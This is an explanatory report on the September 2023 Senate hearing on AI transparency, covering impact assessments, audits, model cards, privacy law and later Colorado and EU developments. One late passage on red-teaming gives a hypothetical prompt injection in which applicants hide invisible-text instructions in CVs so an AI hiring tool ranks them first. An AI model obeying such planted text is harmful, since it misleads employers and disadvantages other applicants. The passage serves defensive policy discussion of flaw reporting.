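# The Senate Commerce Hearing "The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence" (12 September 2023)

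## The hearing, its witnesses and the rules in force at the time

On 12 September 2023 a subcommittee of the United States Senate held a hearing called "The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence". The senators wanted to know what companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) should have to disclose, and to whom. Transparency can mean many things in this field. Rob Strayer, one of the four witnesses, defined it in his written testimony as "being clear about how an AI system is built, operates, and functions", which covers both a one-line notice that a customer is typing to a chatbot and a technical file on the data behind a medical model.

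The main proposals would require companies to assess the harms of their high-risk uses of AI, meaning uses that help decide something important in a person's life, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Developers would have to document their data and models and let outsiders test them, and content made by AI would have to carry a label. In September 2023, no federal law imposed any of these duties across the economy.

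### The hearing and its record

A Senate subcommittee is a small panel drawn from a standing committee. At a hearing, its members question invited witnesses, accept documents and publish the record. They do not pass laws. A bill needs the votes of both houses of Congress and, normally, the president's signature, and most bills never get that far. A hearing can put companies' positions on the record and show senators where opposition will come from. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired the full Commerce Committee, to which the subcommittee belonged. In *Opening Statement*, a transcript that also covers her questions to the witnesses, Cantwell (2023) described the day's purpose modestly, as "stimulating some input".

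The fullest source is the printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). John Hickenlooper of Colorado, chair of the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security, opened the session, which ran from 2:33 to 4:30 p.m. Ten senators attended. The Democrats were Hickenlooper, Cantwell, Amy Klobuchar, Tammy Baldwin, Ben Ray Luján and Peter Welch; the Republicans were Marsha Blackburn, Deb Fischer, Jerry Moran and Todd Young. Baldwin, Welch and Fischer did not speak, and Klobuchar asked her questions by video. When Hickenlooper left to vote, Cantwell took over and spent most of her time on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people or events) and the finances of local newspapers.

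The committee also printed statements from four people who did not testify:

- Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the full committee
- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank
- Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation
- Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank

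All four warned against broad new mandates more firmly than any witness at the table did. Most of the opposition is therefore missing from the video of the hearing.

After the hearing, senators had until 26 September to submit written questions, and Hickenlooper asked the witnesses to reply by 10 October. Six senators sent questions: Klobuchar, Luján, Hickenlooper, Welch, Cruz and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. Cruz and Schatz had not attended the hearing, so witnesses had to answer Cruz directly only in writing.

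### Whom the witnesses spoke for

Victoria Espinel was chief executive of BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. Its 39 members included Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, but not OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic. Espinel told Schatz in writing that BSA's members generally do not deal with individual consumers, though the hearing was about consumers. Espinel asked Congress to soon pass a law requiring companies to assess high-risk uses of AI.

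Strayer spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), where he ran the policy team. Before joining ITI, he was a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, working on cyber and communications policy. ITI's membership was broader than BSA's and included makers of hardware, semiconductors and network equipment as well as internet and software companies. He told Cruz that ITI mainly represents large companies. He wanted Congress to look for gaps in existing law before writing new laws.

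Ramayya Krishnan was the dean of Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy and did not represent an industry. His proposals were the most technical of the four witnesses' and included outside checks on AI systems in high-stakes uses.

The fourth witness, Sam Gregory, ran WITNESS, a human rights organisation that had spent three decades helping people film abuses and have their footage believed. It had worked on deepfakes since 2018. WITNESS also belonged to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a technical standard for recording how media was made. Gregory had co-chaired C2PA's taskforce on threats and harms, but he told the senators he was not speaking for the group.

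Espinel and Krishnan also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had created to advise the administration, but neither testified in that role. When Cantwell pressed Espinel on what the committee had concluded about deepfakes and international cooperation, Espinel answered that there were significant restrictions on what she could say in public, so the senators learned little about the committee's advice.

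### From data to application, and who answers for what

Krishnan described the making of an AI product to the senators as a chain with three links. The first is the training data, which is the text, images or records the system learns from. The second is the model, the trained program that turns an input into a prediction, a score or a piece of content. The third is the application, a product that uses the model, such as a tool that ranks job candidates. A different organisation may control each link. A hospital might buy one firm's application, which runs on another firm's model, trained on data that neither the hospital nor its supplier has seen. Krishnan complained that the leading vendors would not disclose what data they had used or how they had trained their models, which leaves everyone further down the chain without that information.

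Espinel divided the chain differently, separating the developer, which designs, codes or produces an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. A software company that builds a speech recognition system is a developer. A bank that uses an AI system to help decide who gets a loan is a deployer. The distinction matters because the two know different things. The developer can describe the training data but generally cannot see what happens after the sale. The bank knows how its staff use the system, how much human oversight there is and what applicants complain about. It also has a record of the loans it made, so it can check whether one part of the community is doing worse than the rest.

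A law that put every duty on either the developer or the deployer would therefore require information that company doesn't have. Strayer agreed with the distinction and said that the deployer should tell consumers about the AI, and that the developer's terms of sale should not forbid it. The division also suits BSA's members, which sell to other businesses, because it leaves the duties about day-to-day use largely with their customers. But when Klobuchar asked whether both sides are responsible for reducing risk before a system goes on the market, Espinel said both should have obligations that fit what each one does.

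The two-way split leaves some companies out. If someone makes a fake video with one firm's tool and posts it on another firm's social network, the second firm neither built nor used the tool. Gregory therefore argued for a "pipeline of responsibility" that runs from the makers of the underlying models through application builders to the platforms that spread the content.

### The rules of September 2023

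Existing law already applied to AI. A lender that discriminates breaks civil rights law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision, and Cruz cited the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Credit Reporting Act among the laws that applied. Strayer gave a longer list, ranging from copyright to product liability. Young, the Indiana Republican, thought existing law would deal with the vast majority of concerns. But the United States had no general federal privacy law, and no federal statute governing how companies across the economy managed the risks of AI.

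That second gap was where the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) came in. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, had published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It arranges a company's work under four functions, which the bank's loan system can illustrate:

- **Govern:** the bank decides who answers for the system and what approvals it needs.
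- **Map:** staff work out where the system fits into lending, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** they test for those problems, for instance by comparing error rates between groups of applicants.
- **Manage:** they act on the results, which may mean fixing the system or taking it out of use.

The framework also encourages companies to consult outsiders, to keep collecting feedback after release and to plan for incidents. It explicitly allows for conflicts between its goals. For example, according to Espinel's written testimony, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can in turn affect how fair its decisions are.

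Almost everyone in the Senate Commerce Committee's record liked the AI RMF, including Thierer. Part of the reason must be that it was voluntary. Espinel praised it but said it was not sufficient. Omaar doubted that any technical standard could settle the harder questions, and gave the example of two shopping sites whose recommendation systems both work without error. One considers only a customer's tastes and the other also considers price, so they may make different suggestions to richer and poorer customers. No measurement can establish which system is fair. Krishnan saw a partial solution in the framework's "profiles", versions adapted to particular uses, which could set the level of acceptable risk for each use.

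NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework is voluntary for companies, but federal agencies have had to use it since 2017. Krishnan wanted the same rule for the AI RMF, and Moran told the hearing he had written an amendment to the annual defence bill that would introduce it.

In April 2023, Hickenlooper and Blackburn sent a letter asking whether companies were using the framework. Hickenlooper said at the hearing that it went to tech companies, but the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper Chairs Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) identifies the recipients as technology associations. That fits better with the testimony, since both BSA and ITI mentioned receiving the senators' inquiry. Hickenlooper said the replies showed that the framework was helping companies build accountability and fairness into their products. This is weak evidence, because trade associations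 were describing their own members' good conduct and the senators cited no outside check of it.

On 21 July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The commitment most relevant to this hearing was to develop ways for people to tell when AI had generated audio or visual content. Companies faced no penalty under the commitments for breaking them. Cruz objected that only large AI companies had signed.

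Europe was closest to passing a binding law. The European Union's AI Act was still in "trilogue", the three-way talks in which the European Parliament, the member states' Council and the European Commission settle a final text, and Espinel expected them to finish by the end of 2023. The drafts sorted uses of AI by risk, with heavier duties for uses such as credit scoring. They also required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system and that deepfakes be disclosed. Strayer wrote to Cruz objecting that both the Parliament's and the Council's drafts applied high-risk duties to general-purpose models as a class. In his view, those duties should depend on how someone uses the model. The outcome mattered to American senators because, as Welch pointed out, US internet companies tend to follow EU rules everywhere they operate, which is known as the "Brussels effect".

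### What the senators said they wanted

Blackburn called the week "AI Week on the Hill". At 2:35 p.m., two minutes after Hickenlooper opened his hearing, a Judiciary subcommittee began another in a different Senate building, with witnesses from Nvidia, Microsoft and Boston University. Klobuchar and Blackburn took part in both. The Judiciary hearing was considerably more ambitious. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had come with a blueprint for legislation that included licences for companies developing high-risk AI and an independent body to oversee them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licences for advanced models. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, announced that his company was endorsing the White House commitments that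 day. The next day, 13 September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of his "AI Insight Forums", where senators met technology executives and other invited guests.

Hickenlooper (2023), in *Opening Statement As Delivered*, named three aims, which were to help Americans understand what AI can and cannot do, to reduce its risks to consumers, and to raise public trust through transparency. He said Congress would set "reasonable rules of the road" but did not say what they should be. The closest he came to a specific request was a letter that he and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, had just sent to the White House, urging federal standards to help consumers identify AI-made content.

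Blackburn, the subcommittee's senior Republican, worried more about overregulation. She thought discussion of AI had focused on doomsday scenarios at the expense of its benefits, and she wanted any regulation to preserve an innovative economy and avoid giving China an advantage. But she had worked for a decade on a national privacy law and said it should be the first step. Hickenlooper and Cantwell also called for one, and Moran found it "annoying" to have moved on to AI with the privacy question still unresolved. The need for a privacy law was the clearest point of agreement between the parties at the hearing, though it only partly overlapped with the hearing's stated topic.

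Cantwell said that a scammer had recently phoned a family in Pierce County, Washington, using AI to imitate their daughter's voice. The scammer claimed that there had been a car crash and that a man would hurt the daughter unless the family wired $10,000. Cantwell had heard of the case second-hand and did not say whether the family paid. She also cited a fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon that had caused a dip in the stock market. She praised the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, for its work on detecting such material, and said she planned to introduce a bill.

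## Should companies be required to assess high-risk uses?

Espinel asked Congress to pass a law requiring companies that develop or deploy AI for high-risk uses to run a risk management programme, carry out annual impact assessments of those uses, and publicly certify that they had done both. BSA had been calling for mandatory assessments since 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

A company could base its permanent risk management programme on the AI RMF. The programme would also set out when engineers have to consult compliance staff and how they record problems. An impact assessment covers a single system. Espinel told Cruz in writing that a developer's assessment would generally cover the system's intended use, its known limitations, the known and likely risks, what the developer did about them, the type of training data, and how the developer tested the system before selling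 it. If the assessment found a serious problem, the company might change the algorithm or reconsider using it.

Espinel cited privacy law as a precedent. Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already required assessments from companies that sold personal data or used it for targeted advertising, and more states were about to follow. She argued that companies could adapt a process many of them already had.

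The duty to assess would apply to systems that determine whether someone can get housing, a job, credit, education, health care or insurance, or enter a place open to the public. It would not apply to software that reminds people to attach a file to an email. Krishnan had a broader idea of high risk. When Young asked him for clear cases, he began with autonomous vehicles, which can kill people but do not make decisions about eligibility.

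Under this proposal, nobody outside the company would have to see the assessment. Espinel asked for public certification, so people would learn that a company says it did the work but not what it found. In her testimony, she named no regulator to review the assessments and no penalty for a bad one. She defended internal assessments to Cruz by saying that staff can consider information that would be hard to show outsiders without exposing trade secrets or personal data. That is reasonable, but it makes the proposal depend heavily on companies' internal processes. Hickenlooper asked both trade associations how companies settle a disagreement between their engineers and an internal review board. Espinel described a first review by designated staff and a more detailed one for riskier systems, and Strayer said that boards collect diverse perspectives, but neither said whose view would prevail.

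### The hospital algorithm

Espinel's most useful example was an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was for people with complex, continuing health needs, although her testimony described them as patients in need of urgent care. The algorithm's developer could not measure future medical need directly, so it had the algorithm predict how much each patient would cost. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients had less access to health care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

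*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) measured the effect at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. Black patients made up 17.7% of that group, but would have made up 46.5% if the algorithm had ranked equally sick patients equally.

The developer made the mistake early, when deciding what to predict, a step Espinel called "problem formulation". An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught it, because the algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. Checking that the training data contained enough Black patients would not have helped either. At the problem formulation step, an assessor should ask whether cost is an equally good stand-in for need in every group. The assessor can then test the answer by comparing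 how ill Black and white patients with the same score are. A good test may require both the developer and the hospital, because the developer chooses what to predict but the hospital holds the medical records.

The assessment Espinel described might not have caught the error. The list she gave Cruz, who was worried about paperwork, covers *known* limitations and *known* risks. A developer that had never noticed the problem could fill in such a form honestly and still sell the same algorithm. A short form takes less work to complete, but it is also more likely to miss an error nobody has thought to look for.

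### Should Congress check existing law first?

Strayer (2023), in *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*, argued that Congress should legislate only if existing law is insufficient or there is none. He said the government should first identify the risk in a specific use of AI, then work out which existing laws cover it and where they fall short. Before adopting new requirements, it should also check whether existing international standards could meet them. Strayer feared layers of conflicting rules, and he argued that regulators cannot effectively enforce a duty to manage risk until there are agreed ways of measuring it.

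Young wanted existing law to be the "litmus test" for each use of AI, with carefully targeted rules where it fell short. He concluded that agencies would need many more people who understand the technology to work out how old statutes apply to new systems.

The hospital algorithm is a hard case for this approach. Civil rights law already barred hospitals that take federal money from discriminating by race, so a quick review might find no gap. But that prohibition did not make anyone look for the problem. A patient with a low score could not compare it with other people's scores and medical records. Outside researchers found the pattern because they had access to the data. Espinel told Cruz that one purpose of an assessment is to find out whether a system may violate an existing law. She did not oppose reviewing the statutes, and said BSA had encouraged agencies to do it, but she did not want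 Congress to wait for the results.

Strayer's sequence also has no deadline. The main international standard he pointed to, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, was still in preparation in September 2023. It came out that December, but other standards will always be unfinished, and opponents of a law can cite them as a reason to wait.

Cruz wanted Congress to wait longer. "Let's pause before we regulate", he wrote, arguing that Congress understood so little about AI that it would do more harm than good. He wanted to follow the example of the 1990s, when the United States chose not to regulate the internet heavily and went on to produce the world's most successful internet companies. He wanted the government to enforce existing laws as written, and did not think discrimination, misinformation or security clearly deserved new regulation.

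The headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Should Mandate AI Guidelines for Transparency and Labeling, Say Witnesses* (2023) roughly fits three of the four witnesses. Espinel, Krishnan and Gregory all wanted legal requirements of some kind. Strayer, whom the article never mentions, wanted Congress to establish first that there was a gap. He was open to some regulation, though. He told Blackburn that Congress had to do both a privacy law and AI regulation, and he told Hickenlooper that the riskiest uses should face stricter risk management than predictive text in an email. He also suggested a lower standard for small businesses and for experiments not meant for commercial release, an exception that Espinel's proposal did not include.

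### Would mandatory assessments slow AI down?

Cruz compared impact assessments to the reviews required by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), under which federal agencies study the environmental effects of a project before approving it. He wrote that these reviews now average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years. Thierer (2023) similarly argued that because developers update some AI systems weekly or even daily, many mandated assessments would be "obsolete before they were completed". He also warned that a formal process would create "veto points", stages at which opponents of AI could hold up a product. He doubted that auditors could settle much, because he saw no scientifically correct amount of privacy or safety for them to measure against.

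These would be strong objections to a law requiring a regulator to approve each system before its release, but Espinel proposed that companies do their own assessments, with nobody else signing them off. Her plan therefore involves no queue at an agency and no hearing for an opponent to exploit. The lack of outside review would also give the public little reason to trust the results. Adding an outside reviewer would make the assessments more credible, but it would bring back some of the delay that Thierer worried about.

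The point about obsolescence is partly right, because a yearly assessment of a system that changes weekly will mostly describe versions no longer in use. But some errors survive updates. The hospital algorithm would still have been predicting cost even if it had received new data every week. Espinel also expected the risk management programme to run continuously, because a system can become less accurate as the world comes to differ from its training data.

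Cruz asked Espinel for concrete evidence of what mandatory assessments would cost large, medium and small businesses. She replied that a focused set of questions would reduce the burden and that companies could reuse one process across several states, but she gave no figures. The hearing record therefore doesn't show whether the assessments would be cheap or, despite the comparison with NEPA, ruinously expensive.

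### Mandates, self-regulation and rights

Both trade associations said their members already assessed their systems. Strayer told Welch that ITI's members were committed to "conducting impact and risk assessments throughout the development and deployment lifecycle". The disagreement was therefore over whether the law should require these assessments.

One argument for leaving assessments to companies is that they know their own products and can change their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. Huddleston recommended "soft law", such as working groups in which companies, officials and others agree on good practice, which government could later formalise if necessary. Espinel also valued voluntary assessments, and BSA had published its own guide to doing them, but she objected that they only improve the companies that choose to do them. A careless lender is unlikely to volunteer,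 and its customers can't easily find out that it hasn't done an assessment.

Omaar suggested something in between, in a statement that the committee printed. After an algorithm caused harm, regulators would consider whether the company had intended the harm or been negligent, and what it had done to prevent it. Companies that had behaved responsibly would face little or no penalty. This would give companies a reason to assess their systems without dictating how. But it depends on someone discovering the harm, which was difficult with the hospital algorithm.

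She also objected to singling out AI, arguing that if a decision is risky, it should not matter whether a person or a program makes it. This seems right as a matter of fairness to someone refused a loan. But there is a practical reason to look harder at software, because one mistake in a widely sold program can affect every customer's decisions at once. Omaar also considered AI in lending and employment to be outside the subcommittee's scope, although those were two of the main uses Espinel wanted its bill to cover.

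Gregory had the opposite complaint, that an approach based only on risk "may result in regulatory gaps". He thought it lets companies decide much of what counts as a risk, and that the people already most exposed to harm would be the most likely to go unprotected. Whether a use is dangerous depends on the context and on who is affected. He wanted the law to start from people's constitutional and human rights, and he wanted companies to assess a system's effects on human rights before and after releasing it, with third-party audits.

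Gregory told Welch that users should have to opt in before companies train on their data, because privacy should be the default. A company taking a risk-based approach might use the data unless it expected harm, perhaps with a way to opt out. Gregory's approach protects people even when a company has judged the risk to be low. But it was less developed as legislation than Espinel's. He listed existing privacy law, the White House's AI Bill of Rights and several other documents as a basis for action, without saying which new rights people could enforce or against whom.

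### Does a privacy law have to come first?

Blackburn asked Strayer how important it was to ITI's members to have a national privacy law before Congress moved on to AI. According to the official transcript, he supported one, then said, "we don't think those need to be done--but needs to be done first", and finished by saying that both had to be done. This leaves it unclear whether he thought the privacy law had to come first. His written testimony makes it more likely that he did not, because it called a federal privacy law "a necessary complement" to any AI legislation and set no order.

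ITI wanted privacy legislation kept separate from the regulation of algorithms. It had objected to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill, for including mandatory impact assessments and reviews of how algorithms were designed, which it considered premature and broad enough to cover a lot of software that wasn't AI. Cantwell wanted to combine the two subjects in a privacy law with a "bright line" against discrimination. She feared that a learning system could pick up something like redlining (denying services to whole neighbourhoods, often by race) and repeat it for years without anyone noticing. Senators who agreed that privacy should come first could still disagree about whether the privacy bill should regulate algorithms. Gregory asked for both a comprehensive privacy law and privacy rights within AI legislation.

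### Do industry groups support the laws they can shape?

Cruz wrote to Strayer that large companies were dominating the discussion of AI regulation. He said that no small company had taken part in Schumer's first forum and that big firms can absorb compliance costs that would hurt a start-up. Strayer agreed that badly designed rules would hit small businesses especially hard, but most of his reply repeated, almost word for word, what he had told Welch about competition.

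BSA's position fits the suspicion fairly well. The association published a method for impact assessments and then asked Congress to require them. Its members had already paid for risk management programmes, so a mandate would cost them less than it would cost a competitor without one. Companies would also keep the assessments internal. But there is an innocent explanation too. A careful company has good reason to want its rivals to be careful, and Espinel argued that customers will only buy AI they trust. The law would also have bound BSA's own members, as developers and deployers.

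Cruz asked which of BSA's members wanted government-mandated assessments, and whether they wanted them annually. Espinel said that BSA supported annual assessments and gave the address of its membership list. She did not say how many of the 39 companies individually supported them.

Companies can influence rules more directly by writing exceptions for their own products. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported for NPR that tech companies were trying to write state safety rules for chatbots that would exempt some of their key products. Espinel's proposal did exempt a lot of everyday office software of the kind BSA's members sell, but through a general test of risk that would apply equally to everyone else's software. It makes more sense to judge a bill by what it requires, and of whom, than by whether a company helped draft it.

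### What became of the proposal

At the hearing, Klobuchar said she was working with Thune on a bill to make companies that develop and use AI identify and reduce risks, with oversight by the Commerce Department. The two senators introduced it in November 2023 as the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, with Hickenlooper and Luján among the co-sponsors. The bill would have required companies to report to the department on high-impact uses and, for a smaller group of "critical-impact" systems, to assess the risks and certify compliance with federal standards. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

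The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that use AI to score customers' credit, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator, which Espinel's plan would not have required. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, largely because the technical standards were not ready. This lends some support to Strayer's warning about legislating before standards exist, although the Commission proposed delaying the duties rather than dropping them.

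In the United States, the argument moved to the states and to whether Congress should stop them from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Cruz championed a version in the Senate, but Blackburn eventually led the effort to remove it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

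Colorado, Hickenlooper's own state, came closest to enacting what Espinel had described. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI required deployers to have a risk management programme and complete annual impact assessments, and it gave developers separate duties. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to June and then repealed and replaced it on 14 May, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reported. No company ever had to comply with the original. The replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

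*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives the fullest account here of the duties under Colorado's new AI law. Developers must tell deployers a system's purpose, known limits, categories of training data and proper use. Deployers must keep records and notify people before using the system for an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the system's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

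Annual impact assessments do not appear in 葉's list of duties, though a news summary may leave things out. *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the revision as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes, roughly as Thierer had recommended. The new rights may help an applicant turned down because of a wrong figure in their file more than an assessment they would never see. Those rights would help less with an error like the hospital algorithm's, because a patient could learn why their own score was low but not that equally sick people of another race were scoring higher.

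By October 2026 the dispute was about the detailed rules. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries wanted the attorney general to revisit his draft, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objected that this promise would not be binding later. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs, the same figure that Cruz had failed to get from Espinel three years earlier. The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, pressed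 for stronger rules.

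## Should training data and models be documented and tested by outsiders?

Under Espinel's proposal, companies would check their own systems. Krishnan wanted outsiders involved, because the leading vendors kept their data and training methods secret. Those methods included "alignment", further training meant to stop a model from giving toxic or harmful answers. In *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety and Data Security*, Krishnan (2023) argued that this secrecy threatened people's privacy and let companies use copyrighted work without paying. It also left employers and hospitals relying on systems whose biases and errors they could not properly check.

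He asked Congress to require a standard record of training data and a test report for any AI system put to high-stakes use. He also wanted a national team to deal with failures after release.

### How the checks would work

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor built it on another company's language model, then trained it further on 200,000 old applications, each marked with whether the person got the job.

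The data record would show where the applications came from, whether the source was public or private, and what right the vendor had to use them. The developer of the language model would have to document its own data in the same way. The data record would also include the bias analysis and the standard used for it. If past recruiters favoured men, a tool trained on their choices may learn to do the same, so the vendor might compare how often equally experienced men and women were hired.

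An auditor would verify all this, much as accountants verify a company's financial statements. Krishnan also compared the record to a nutrition label, but shoppers read a label in seconds, while audited accounts are long and mostly for specialists. Luján, who had championed simple labels for broadband services, liked the short version. But a job applicant could do little with even a short list of data sources. A long list would be more useful to the employer's lawyers, or to a photographer who suspects that a company has copied her pictures.

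The model validation report would describe what the finished ranking tool is for and how reliably it works under stated conditions. NIST would write standards for fields such as recruiting, health care and criminal justice, and an auditor would apply them before anyone used the tool on real applicants. The auditor could run applications the vendor had never seen through the tool, count how often it ranked qualified people too low, and compare the results for different groups. The employer could then read the report before buying. Krishnan modeled the idea on Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products for safety. Thierer's warning about delay applies much more here than to Espinel's internal assessments, because the auditor must finish before the tool goes into use.

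Hickenlooper asked in writing about red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave before its release. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Krishnan replied that recent exercises had focused too narrowly on "prompt hacking", or finding requests that make a model give a bad answer. He said testers should look for ordinary errors as well as deliberate attacks, such as corrupting the training data. They should also consider how people use the system, since a recruiter who opens only the first ten applications can turn a small ranking error into a rejection.

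Some problems would still appear only after release. For example, applicants might discover that they can get the tool to rank them first by adding an instruction in invisible text to their CVs. Krishnan wanted a national team to record such flaws, investigate them and help developers fix them. It would connect vendors, deployers and users, so a flaw that one employer found could be fixed in other products built on the same model. Some of its work would be classified, because it would also handle threats such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons.

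The precedent was the computer emergency response team set up after the Morris worm, a program that spread through the early internet in 1988 and disrupted many of its computers. Krishnan wanted Congress to build the AI version quickly inside existing federally funded research centres, and the Software Engineering Institute was among those he named. That institute belongs to Carnegie Mellon, his own university, and runs the original response team. He therefore had an institutional interest in the proposal, though the institute is also an obvious place to look for people with the right experience.

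Krishnan told Welch that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, with more money and expertise. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would oversee the hiring tool. A new commission would coordinate standards with other countries. His testimony doesn't say who would choose or pay the auditors, which is a serious omission because an auditor who hopes for repeat business from a vendor has a reason to be lenient.

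### Do model cards already do this?

Strayer told the senators that ITI's members were already publishing model cards, short documents describing a model's intended uses, data and limits. He called the cards "pretty fulsome explanations". Krishnan told Luján that they describe data only at a high level and follow no standard template detailed enough for his purpose. A model card may be enough for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but it is less useful to an employer comparing two hiring tools, because each vendor chooses what to include and no outsider has to check it.

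Strayer also warned that making companies disclose source code or other sensitive intellectual property could put trade secrets at risk and help malicious actors manipulate a system. The second concern is persuasive for a spam or fraud filter, since publishing exactly what the filter looks for would help people get past it. Krishnan did not ask for source code, but his data record would still expose some commercial secrets, because competitors would like to know which data a successful developer chose. Letting the auditor see the full list in confidence and publishing only a summary could reduce this problem.

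Strayer's and Krishnan's positions on testing overlapped. Strayer wanted the government to fund research into measuring how well models perform, which he thought would make risk management "more concrete and objective". Krishnan's validation report would depend on that research, but the two disagreed about whether Congress should require the report before the measurements were ready.

### Can an auditor judge an algorithm?

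Thierer argued that auditing an algorithm is unlike auditing a ledger, "where the numbers either add up or don't". But checking much of the data record is fairly similar to auditing a ledger. For example, an auditor can check whether the vendor has a licence to use the 200,000 applications, although lawyers may disagree about what the licence allows.

His argument is stronger against the validation report. An auditor can measure how often the tool wrongly ranks qualified women low, but that doesn't settle how many such errors are acceptable, or whether to accept more errors overall to narrow the gap between men and women. NIST would have to make some of those choices before the auditor could vouch that the tool is fit for use. If the auditor instead published the error rates without a verdict, each employer would have to make the choices itself.

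Thierer also wanted policy to focus on how algorithms perform rather than on their inputs or design. By that standard, the validation report is a better proposal than the data record, which covers only inputs, because it tests results. He worried that audits would invite politicians to meddle with the algorithms behind speech platforms. That concern has little to do with ranking job applicants, but it would matter if Congress defined "high-stakes" broadly enough to include social media feeds.

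Omaar's objection concerned explainability, the ability to explain why a system produced a particular result. In her statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, she said that the most accurate methods often provide no explanation, while simpler systems that follow written rules are easier to understand but tend to be less accurate. According to a 2022 paper she cited, nobody had systematically studied how often this trade-off occurs. She therefore recommended funding the research and weighing any transparency rule against its effect on accuracy.

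This objection applies to a law that requires the vendor to tell an applicant why the tool ranked her ninetieth, but it barely applies to Krishnan's data record. Recording where the applications came from does not change the tool's accuracy, and neither does publishing its error rates. Accuracy could fall if the vendor discovered that it had no right to some of the data and had to remove it, but the loss would come from respecting other people's rights.

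Because Omaar wanted the law to treat human and AI decisions alike, she also criticised the original EU proposal for requiring "error-free" data and more interpretability than human minds offer. A recruiter may be unable to say honestly why one applicant seemed better than another, so it would be odd to demand a perfect explanation from software. But employers in 2023 were already expected, under federal guidelines from 1978, to show that a selection test was related to the job if it disproportionately screened out one race or sex. Requiring similar test evidence for an AI tool would not hold it to a higher standard than a paper exam.

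### What do creators and newspapers get?

Hickenlooper first asked the witnesses what rights people have over AI systems' use of their creations. Krishnan described artists who put work online hoping to earn money from visitors. An AI developer copies the work, and the resulting model produces images in the same style, which may reduce the artists' income.

He suggested a University of Chicago technique that alters an image in ways people cannot see but that make it harder for a model to learn the artist's style. A developer who wanted a usable copy would have to buy a licence. Gregory added that creators could attach information to their files about which uses they allow. Both ideas put the work on the artist, and neither helps with pictures that companies have already collected. Developers also have an incentive to find ways around the alterations.

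Krishnan's written proposal puts more of the burden on developers. He said they should obey robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages of a website to leave alone, and let owners withdraw data already collected from future training. He thought companies should train on chatbot conversations only if the user opts in. He did not explain why artists should have to opt out while chatbot users are excluded by default, possibly because conversations are private and the artists' pictures are already published.

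Klobuchar asked Gregory whether creators should be paid fairly for what they contribute to AI models. He said they should, and that there needed to be better ways to find out which content goes into the models. Klobuchar and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a bill to make tech companies negotiate with news organisations over the use of their content.

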